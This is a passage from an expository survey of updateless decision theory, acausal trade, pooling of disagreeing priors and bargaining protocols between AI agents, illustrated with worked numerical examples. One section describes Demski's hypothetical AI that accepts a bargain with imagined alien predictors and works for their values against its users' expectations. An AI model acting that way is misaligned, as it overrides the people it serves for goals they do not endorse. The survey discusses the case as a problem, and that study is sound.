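Private information can only discourage trade in this setting. If there are very many universes, and the shared prior treats them all alike, Iris's odds of Jonas's type to hers can't be higher than Jonas's own, because each counts their own existence as evidence for their own kind. The trade with benefits of 0.5 requires the reverse, so only players with different priors would make it. (Treutlein doesn't draw these conclusions, but they follow from the model.)

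Treutlein leaves different priors for later work and warns that they could reduce the gains from trade further or "completely break the analysis". The choice of a compromise is one weak point. Treutlein uses a version of the Nash bargaining solution, proposed by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972, that weights each type by its prior probability. Players with different priors would calculate different weights and aim at different compromises. But Treutlein proves that the cooperators can reach a Pareto-optimal outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities.

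Reasoning alone doesn't lead the players to a particular compromise either. Treutlein uses an equilibrium concept for agents who treat their own choices as evidence about others' choices, and shows that any outcome that every player likes at least as much as the selfish outcome is an equilibrium. The players need matching expectations about each other to reach the same equilibrium. Treutlein considers it too strong to assume that their expectations match unless something makes them match, such as repeated interaction or mutual simulation.

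### Compromises made before anyone knows their position

Oesterheld considers updateless agents in an example about cake. Two agents will each control a distant machine that makes only one flavour, strawberry or vanilla. The first values a portion of strawberry at 2 and a portion of vanilla at 1, and the second values them the other way round. Once they know the flavour, each can send either one portion to themselves or 1.2 portions to the other.

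| Plan | First agent, if strawberry | First agent, if vanilla | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

The second agent's figures are the same with the flavours reversed. Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the last plan. If the machine then makes vanilla, the first agent gets nothing under that plan and would rather switch to the second. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit to being updateless before they learn facts like the flavour.

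This works because both consider the flavours equally likely. The first agent prefers the last plan to the second only if they give strawberry a probability above 3/8, and the second agent must give vanilla at least as much. If each thinks the other's favourite flavour has a 70% chance, neither wants the last plan. (These thresholds follow from Oesterheld's figures.)

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay published by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, raises a related doubt about whether there is any true original position from which to agree on an updateless compromise. (MSR stands for "multiverse-wide superrationality", the older name for evidential cooperation.) Even people who have barely considered the subject have a rough idea whether their values would gain or lose from such a compromise. Someone who commits because they expect to gain can't assume that people without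 that expectation will also commit, so a small difference in outlook may break the link between their decisions.

Oesterheld expects the terms of a universe-wide compromise to be fairly stable, because nobody is likely to learn enough about the whole universe to know that they are on the losing side. This eases the worry that later evidence will upset the compromise, but it doesn't help agents whose priors put them on different sides from the start.

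### Bargains with worlds that only one prior takes seriously

In the cases so far, both parties had some reason to take each other's world seriously, but an updateless agent with a broad prior may also bargain with the inhabitants of worlds that nobody around it has thought of. In *Policy Alignment*, Demski imagines an AI whose utility function exactly matches its users' and whose prior covers every world a computer program could generate. This prior might give some strange world a higher probability than it gives ours. That world's inhabitants, who are powerful predictors, ask the AI to promote alien values in most worlds, including Earth, and in return they promote human values in their own.

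The AI serves its users well by accepting the bargain, according to its prior, but the users see a machine working for aliens they don't believe in. Demski doesn't think this particular bargain is very likely, but he finds it quite plausible that such a prior would favour some worlds of this kind. An AI that chose whatever its users expected to be best would accept only if the users approved of the bargain.

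Two updateless agents with different priors could end up serving different imagined partners. Suppose the inhabitants of some imagined world offer 1,000 units of value there for every unit an agent gives up on Earth. The agent accepts if its prior odds of that world to ours are above 1 to 1,000. One agent puts them at 1 in 100 and accepts, while another puts them at 1 in a million and refuses. Now add a second imagined world whose inhabitants make the same offer but want the opposite done on Earth, and let the two agents' odds for it be reversed. The agents have the same goals and the same evidence about Earth, and each works to undo what the other does, for the sake of a world that the other considers negligible. (This example extends Demski's and is not in the literature.)

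An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* proposes giving an AI exactly our own prior, because a prior that is too broad would make the AI sacrifice things to worlds we don't believe in, and one that is too well informed would make it refuse trades we would endorse. Demski answers that we don't know exactly what our prior is. He also considers a prior that limits how much payoffs in other worlds can depend on what the agent does here. The critic objects that unless reality obeys the same limit, this amounts to advising people to be delusional. Demski concedes, for now, that reality doesn't rule out worlds that exceed the limit.

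Another idea, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and a forum member called Diffractor, is to treat the hypotheses in a prior as parties that bargain over what the agent does. Demski leaves open whether a fair bargain could give little to a "greedy" hypothesis, one that makes far too many of the agent's choices matter to its own world. Even if it could, two agents would still need to agree on which hypotheses are greedy, or they would keep acting to benefit different worlds.

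### The case against acausal trade

*Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a recent LessWrong post, argues that such trades are less exotic than they sound, because people already trade without checking that the other side has delivered. In its main example, a historian learns of an ancient civilisation that gave to charity in exchange for apples placed in particular spots. Nothing seems to have destroyed it, so the historian puts an apple in one of those spots and expects the civilisation's descendants to donate 50 dollars.

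One commenter replied that the descendants can still check whether the apple is there. Without any contact, they would have to act on what they think the historian will do, and the charity then gets its money whether or not there is an apple. The historian has a reason to cooperate only if the descendants' prediction depends on what the historian actually does. FairBot meets this condition because it can examine its partner's code, but it is much less clear how strangers in separate worlds could.

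Another commenter thought that nobody could find the right partner, because there are far more possible partners than atoms in the visible universe and even a superintelligence couldn't model them well enough to predict their decisions. A third compared the idea to Pascal's wager, which overlooks the rival gods who might reward different behaviour. Similarly, for any partner who wants an apple in a certain place, there may be any number of others who want something else.

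Rival partners cancel out exactly only if the agent's prior balances what they offer. An agent with a definite prior will usually favor some partners at least slightly, and an agent with a different prior may favor others. The comparison with Pascal's wager is therefore a good reason to distrust any particular bargain, but an updateless agent still has to follow its prior unless that prior reflects the distrust.

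In Armstrong's model, each agent exists with some probability, lives in a separate room and can act only there. He excludes any duty to agents one might have been if things had gone differently, because accepting such a duty could reduce acausal trade to maximising a single universal utility function. Without it, Iris owes Jonas nothing if his world never came about.

In a later post in the series, Armstrong argues that an agent too unusual for others to foresee can often rationally stop cooperating. Distant agents don't know it exists, so its choice doesn't affect how they treat its community. He was thinking of someone unexpectedly put in charge of everything by their community, but an agent with a very odd prior seems to be in the same position.

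The LessWrong post accepts that the subject is less urgent than AI safety and compares it to cosmology. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of work on evidential cooperation says that the topic is not currently one of the center's research priorities. The post still describes a role for acausal trade among AI systems, because an AI can predict a copy of itself far better than it can predict a stranger. Copies also start with the same prior, so they agree about r. Copies that want the same things have little to trade, but developers could give two copies different goals without changing their prior.

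## Proposals for agreeing on a prior or cooperating without one

Copies of one AI system start with the same prior. Agents from different developers would have to agree on one, or find a way to cooperate without it. Every proposal for doing so relies on the parties already having something else in common, and the proposals differ mainly in what that is. (The calculations and conclusions about Rosa, Emil, Ada and Hugo in this section don't come from the literature, except where a source is named.)

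### Averaging the priors

Rosa and Emil could combine their priors and both act on the result. *Linear pooling* averages their probabilities, which gives tails a probability of 0.275. *Geometric pooling* multiplies their probabilities for each branch, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to one. With two branches, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds. Rosa's odds for tails are 1 and Emil's are 1/19, so the pooled odds are about 0.23 and the pooled probability is about 0.19. Paying is the better policy whenever tails has a probability above 1/11, so both agents would pay under either method.

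Now suppose Emil wants to refuse and reports 0.001 instead of 0.05.

| Emil's report | Method | Pooled probability of tails | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Linear | 0.275 | 202.50 |
| 0.05 | Geometric | 0.187 | 105 |
| 0.001 | Linear | 0.251 | 176 |
| 0.001 | Geometric | 0.031 | −66 |

The false report reverses the geometric result but not the linear one. Under geometric pooling, any report below about 1% is enough to reverse the result. Under linear pooling, Rosa's 0.5 alone contributes 0.25, so no report from Emil can bring the average below 1/11. But Rosa can manipulate the linear average by claiming to be certain of tails. The average is then at least 0.5 whatever Emil reports, which favours paying in any game where the prize is larger than the price.

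*Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) models the particular decision that follows the pooling, because predicting how people will misreport their beliefs requires knowing what they want. Agents that read each other's code could check the reports, but developers would then have a reason to build agents with extreme priors.

Honest parties still have to agree on what to average. Suppose the predictor tosses two coins, offers the 1,000 dollars only if both land tails, and otherwise asks for 100. Rosa and Emil both think the coins are independent, and each applies their usual prior to both coins. If they average their probabilities for each coin and then multiply, two tails has a probability of 0.076 and paying is worth −17 dollars. If they average their probabilities for the pair, two tails has a probability of 0.126 and paying is worth 39 dollars. The results differ because linear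 pooling doesn't preserve independence. Under the prior averaged over the pair, one coin is evidence about the other, although neither Rosa nor Emil thinks it is. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) reviews this standard complaint about linear pooling.

The result can also depend on whether agents pool before or after learning. Ada and Hugo give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the coin that favours heads. If they average first, they start at 0.5, and seeing two more heads than tails takes them to 0.84. If they watch the tosses first, they reach 0.98 and 0.38, which average to 0.68. Geometric pooling gives 0.84 in either order. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) lists this property among the standard requirements for pooling methods, but *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that the order may reasonably matter when people start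 from different priors. Two updaters who use linear pooling could therefore disagree about when to pool, while updateless agents can pool the priors they started with.

None of this gives Emil a reason to accept the pooled prior for a single game, but he might accept it for several disputes together. Suppose he and Rosa play the joint mugging twice, with different coins, and again care only about their total money. Their priors are swapped for the second coin, so she gives tails 0.05 and he gives it 0.5. With either kind of pooling, they both pay in both games. By each agent's prior, one game is worth 900 dollars and the other −90, so each expects their total to rise by 810 dollars. Parties who expect their disagreements to balance out like this have a reason to agree in advance to average their priors.

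### Averaging when values differ too

Averaging beliefs also causes problems when the parties want different things. In Critch's cake example, a robot that averages Alice's and Bob's beliefs and weights their utilities equally will cut the cake in half, although both would rather bet on its colour.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) addresses a problem from 1979, when Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that a group generally can't combine its members' beliefs and values separately and still respect their unanimous preferences, unless one member decides everything. Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. As *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* summarises it, when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship satisfies both expected utility theory and the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects. Critch's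 machine avoids dictatorship by shifting weight between its owners as evidence comes in, which an agent with one prior and fixed weights can't do.

The theorems are less troubling if the group has no good reason to follow the unanimous preferences. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) attributes the impossibility to spurious unanimity and avoids it by requiring the group to follow unanimous preferences only when its members have the same tastes.

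Rosa and Emil have the same tastes in the joint mugging, so linear pooling never overrules a preference they share. A plan's expected value under the averaged prior is the average of its expected values under their two priors. Geometric pooling can overrule a shared preference. Suppose both give heads a probability of 0.5, but Rosa gives 0.49 to tails on grass and 0.01 to tails on stone, while Emil gives the reverse. Each way of landing tails is very unlikely under one of their priors, so geometric pooling lowers the probability of both and raises that of heads to 0.78. A mugging with a price of 100 dollars on heads and a prize of 200 on tails then has an expected value of 50 dollars under each of their priors, but −34 under the pooled prior.

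### Fixing a rule for credences in advance

The parties don't need to report their priors if they derive their probabilities from data they have both seen. The LessWrong post that described the threatener and its target proposed that developers agree beforehand on a *loss function*, which measures how badly a probability fits a set of data. In a dispute with high stakes, both AI systems would adopt the probability that best fits their shared observations. This shared prior would prevent the threatener's mistake, and the target couldn't understate its p because neither party would report one.

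The choice of rule still affects who gains. Suppose both systems have observed 22 threateners, 4 of which were the binding kind. If the rule uses the observed frequency, p is 0.18, which is below the target's threshold of 0.2, so the threatener doesn't bind itself. A different rule might add one imaginary case of each kind, a common precaution with small samples. Then p is 5/24, or 0.21, and the target gives in and loses 2. Neither rule leads to disaster, but a developer that expects its system to receive threats will prefer the observed frequency. The developers are therefore bargaining over a prior when they choose a rule, before they know which disputes will arise.

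One reader objected that developers who can coordinate this closely could build one system instead of two. Another replied that the developers may be able to agree on a few matters in advance without being able to cover every situation their systems will face. The proposal also requires both systems to regard the dispute as the same game. Each system has to decide when to use the rule, and that decision may depend on its prior about the other's prior.

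For updateless agents, the rule must specify which data to ignore. In counterfactual mugging, Rosa and Emil have both seen the coin land heads. If they fit a probability to everything they have seen, they assign tails a probability of zero and both refuse to pay. They agree only because both are acting as updaters, and they give up a policy worth 450 dollars by Rosa's prior. If the rule uses only what they saw before the toss, and they saw nothing relevant, there is no data to fit.

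### Agreement protocols

Agents could exchange opinions until they agree, instead of fixing a rule. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how long this takes for people and AI systems that start with different priors. In the simplest case, a person and a robot want their estimates of some quantity to differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. They take turns announcing their estimates and use each other's announcements to rule out states of the world, as Bob and Carly did.

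With a common prior, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on the number of possible states, D. Without one, Nayebi gives a bound that grows in proportion to

D + 1 / (ε² δ²).

The D term covers the messages needed to make a common prior possible. As the agents rule out more states, their posteriors give less information about the priors behind them, until a single prior could have produced both agents' posteriors. The agents then adopt such a prior and continue from there, so Nayebi drops the common prior only as a starting assumption. The agents also have to update throughout.

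Like Aumann's theorem, this doesn't help Rosa and Emil after the toss, because their posteriors already match. It doesn't help them before the toss either. The proof assumes that while two agents disagree, some announcement will soon surprise one of them and rule out a state. But Rosa learns nothing from Emil's 0.05, just as Ada learned nothing from Hugo's opinion, so she and Emil could repeat their numbers forever. The bound therefore can't hold for agents who differ only in their priors. Even when agents have information to exchange, Nayebi's time bound for agents with limited computing power grows exponentially with D.

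### Revising a prior after thinking of something new

An updateless agent might have its own reason to change its prior. Macé and colleagues consider agents that haven't thought of every relevant possibility. When an *open-minded* updateless agent thinks of a new one, it works out what prior it should have started with had it been aware of that possibility. It then adopts the policy that is best under the revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. This differs from updating because the agent doesn't rule out branches that its observations contradict. A *closed-minded* agent sticks to its original plan, even if it later learns of a rule that forbids an action in the plan.

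Their example is the game of Chicken against a predictor that may be crazy. Suppose an agent has never thought of crazy predictors, so it plans always to dare and expects every predictor to swerve. It then sees a predictor dare, which makes it think of crazy predictors. If its revised prior gives them enough probability, it swerves. But an ordinary predictor can foresee this and dare in order to give the agent the idea. The agent then loses 1, whereas the predictor would have swerved against an agent that stuck to its plan.

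Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-mindedness. An *ex ante optimal* agent always follows its revised prior. An *unexploitable* agent does too, unless this would let an adversary profit from making it aware of something, in which case it keeps to its old plan. In the Chicken example, no agent can be both, because swerving lets ordinary predictors exploit it, while daring is suboptimal under its revised prior. Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version, arguing that an agent that endorses its revised prior should accept being exploited sometimes.

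A critic argued on LessWrong that commitment races would then continue in another form, because agents could act crazy to get the possibility that they are crazy into each other's priors. The reply was that others gain only by drawing the agent's attention to things it would have wanted to know about from the start.

If two open-minded agents talk, they could at least come to consider the same possibilities. When Emil mentions weighted coins, Rosa starts to consider them too, whether or not she trusts him. But they still have to decide how probable weighted coins are, and Macé and colleagues leave that to a separate theory of how to set priors.

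One popular theory, *reverse Bayesianism*, requires an agent that thinks of a new possibility to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If Rosa and Emil follow it, her odds for tails will still be 19 times his after their conversation, as they were before. Philosophers have objected that a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other, as the possibility of a weighted coin does for heads and tails.

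The principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to all the hypotheses an agent has thought of. If Rosa and Emil both apply it to a fair coin and a coin that lands tails 2% of the time, both give tails 0.26, value paying at 186 dollars, and pay. If Emil also thinks of a two-headed coin, he gives tails 0.17, and Rosa will do the same once she thinks of one too. Open-minded agents will therefore reach the same prior if they have the same list of hypotheses and the same principle for weighing them. Macé and colleagues would like agents to be able to adopt better principles as they discover them, but aren't sure that there are any.

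In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski considers a more drastic change, in which an agent eventually updates on every fact, but only after a delay. If the predictor returned every week over the same toss, Rosa would pay for a while and then stop, after which she and Emil would act alike. The imaginary critic objects that an agent that updates has an incentive to make itself updateless. Demski answers that nobody has proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either, and that if people can see that a broad prior prevents it from learning, the agent may see this too.

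### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski offered a more concrete proposal in November 2025. *Geometric UDT* treats the hypotheses in a single agent's prior as parties bargaining over the agent's policy. In its example, the designers of a very capable AI assign a probability of one half to human values favouring puppies and one half to their favouring rainbows. The AI will observe which is right within three seconds of starting. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, a world full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and each is worth nothing otherwise.

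| Policy | Expected utility if each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Expected utility if each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it. In the last column, each hypothesis also counts what the AI would have done in the other world (a cross-branch payoff). An updateless AI then always makes rainbows, even if it sees within three seconds that people value puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". He doesn't want to exclude them, because human values may be like this.

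In his solution, the hypotheses bargain over the AI's policy. If they fail to agree, the AI falls back on what an updater would do, which here is to make what people value. The AI chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback, as in the Nash bargaining solution. In the nosy case, anything that helps one hypothesis hurts the other, so the AI keeps to the fallback. If puppies were twice as easy to make in the rainbow world, and rainbows twice as easy to make in the puppy world, the hypotheses would agree to swap, and each would get twice as much.

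Demski distinguishes the AI's *honest* prior, which is how likely it thinks each hypothesis is, from the *fair* prior, under which the bargained policy is optimal. In the nosy case, the honest prior gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. Demski's payoffs imply a fair prior of 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies, which makes all four policies equally good. Making what people value lowers expected utility by 5 units under the honest prior, but it guarantees that the AI never ignores the hypothesis that turns out to be true.

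One commenter thought that the AI should always make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make and it doesn't matter which world is real if both worlds count equally under both hypotheses. Demski accepted this if the even odds describe what people want. But if the odds describe uncertainty about people's true values, he preferred the bargained policy, which he said was better by those values, whatever they are. It is better than an updater's policy in either case, but it beats always making rainbows only if people value puppies. Always making rainbows is then worth 0 and the bargained policy 90, whereas if people value rainbows, the two are worth 200 and 100. Bargaining therefore protects people against the worst result, but that protection has to outweigh a lower average.

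Another problem arises if the prior contains two exactly opposed hypotheses, so that any gain for one is a loss for the other. If a change helps every other hypothesis but leaves these two unaffected, the product of the gains is still zero, and the AI has no reason to make the change. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no change can help one without hurting another. Demski suggests that the AI might then bargain only on behalf of a "winning coalition" designed to include human values. A commenter pointed out that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that leave a hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

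Demski's proposal concerns a single agent, but its simplest form could also help two agents agree. In that form, prior odds affect the choice of policy only through the fallback, which is an updater's policy. So if Rosa and Emil listed the same hypotheses and agreed on what an updater would do, they would choose the same policy even if their priors were far apart.

In counterfactual mugging, the hypotheses could be that the coin lands heads and that it lands tails. An updater refuses to pay, so refusing is the fallback. Under the heads hypothesis, paying loses 100 dollars and gains nothing, so both Rosa and Emil would refuse. In the variant where the predictor asks for 100 dollars on either result and rewards an agent that would have paid on the other, paying leaves the agent 900 dollars better off under both hypotheses. Rosa and Emil would then both pay, whatever their priors.

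But the result depends on how the agents divide the possibilities. If the only hypothesis is that the coin is fair, paying in the original game has an expected value of 450 dollars under that hypothesis, and the agent pays. Demski suggests weighting each hypothesis by its probability, which makes the division less important. For two agents, however, those weights would depend on the prior odds they disagree about. They would have to agree either on how to divide the possibilities or on how to weight them. If they also had different goals, they would need to bargain over whose goals each hypothesis represents.

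### Making disagreement less costly

The parties could also leave their disagreement unresolved and reduce the harm it causes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to a game that are certain to leave every player at least as well off as in the original, however the original would have gone.

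In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each lets a representative decide whether to demand it. If only one demands it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1, and if both do, their armies fight and each gets −3. Neither country can predict what the representatives will do. But the countries can tell them to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, because otherwise a country that kept its army could take the desert.

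The countries don't need to assign probabilities to what their representatives will do, so they don't need to agree on any. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that representatives never choose an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. An updateless representative might violate the second assumption if its prior makes opponents without armies more likely to yield. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to take certain actions.

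The same idea could help the two nations that each give themselves a 70% chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 0.1. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest replacing a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would. These nations couldn't agree on such a lottery, because each would demand at least a 60% chance. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements describes an alternative, in which both sides honour the result of a simulated war. Each nation then expects 0.7 instead of 0.6, so both prefer the simulation. They don't need to agree on who would win, but each must think the simulation gives it the same chance of winning as a real war would.

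The agenda also describes *surrogate goals*, which could protect the target of a threat. The target builds a successor that also cares about something harmless, such as keeping a worthless file, and minds losing it slightly more than the harm a threatener would otherwise threaten. Threateners then have a reason to threaten the file instead. The successor gives in exactly when the target would have, so threateners lose no bargaining power. If a threatener misjudges the target's prior and carries out the threat, it destroys only the file.

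DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Each player has probabilities for what the other's program will be, and these can differ between players and can be wrong. When renegotiating, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept, and the programs switch to an outcome in both sets. If each program would accept only one particular compromise, the players would have to bargain over which one. A program can also use different sets for different opponents, so it can accept a modest outcome from a stubborn opponent without settling for that outcome against a more generous one.

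The players still need to be confident that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a program can make punishment unprofitable by offering its fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder. But it notes that some agents might respond only to whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements, without examining the details.

The players must also know each other's payoffs. This is a strong requirement for updateless agents, because how much each party values a joint policy depends on its prior. Emil's program can't determine whether Rosa would consider joint payment an improvement without her prior for tails. DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that their method can be extended to players with private information.

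Making conflict less harmful may also tempt agents to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two safeguards. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60%, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the other side wouldn't take part, satisfies only participation independence. An updateless agent could easily behave this way, because it sets its demands using its prior probability that others will take part.

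Developers could rule out these arrangements by accident. In the agenda's example, a developer forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. The AI then can't adopt a surrogate goal when no human is available to ask.
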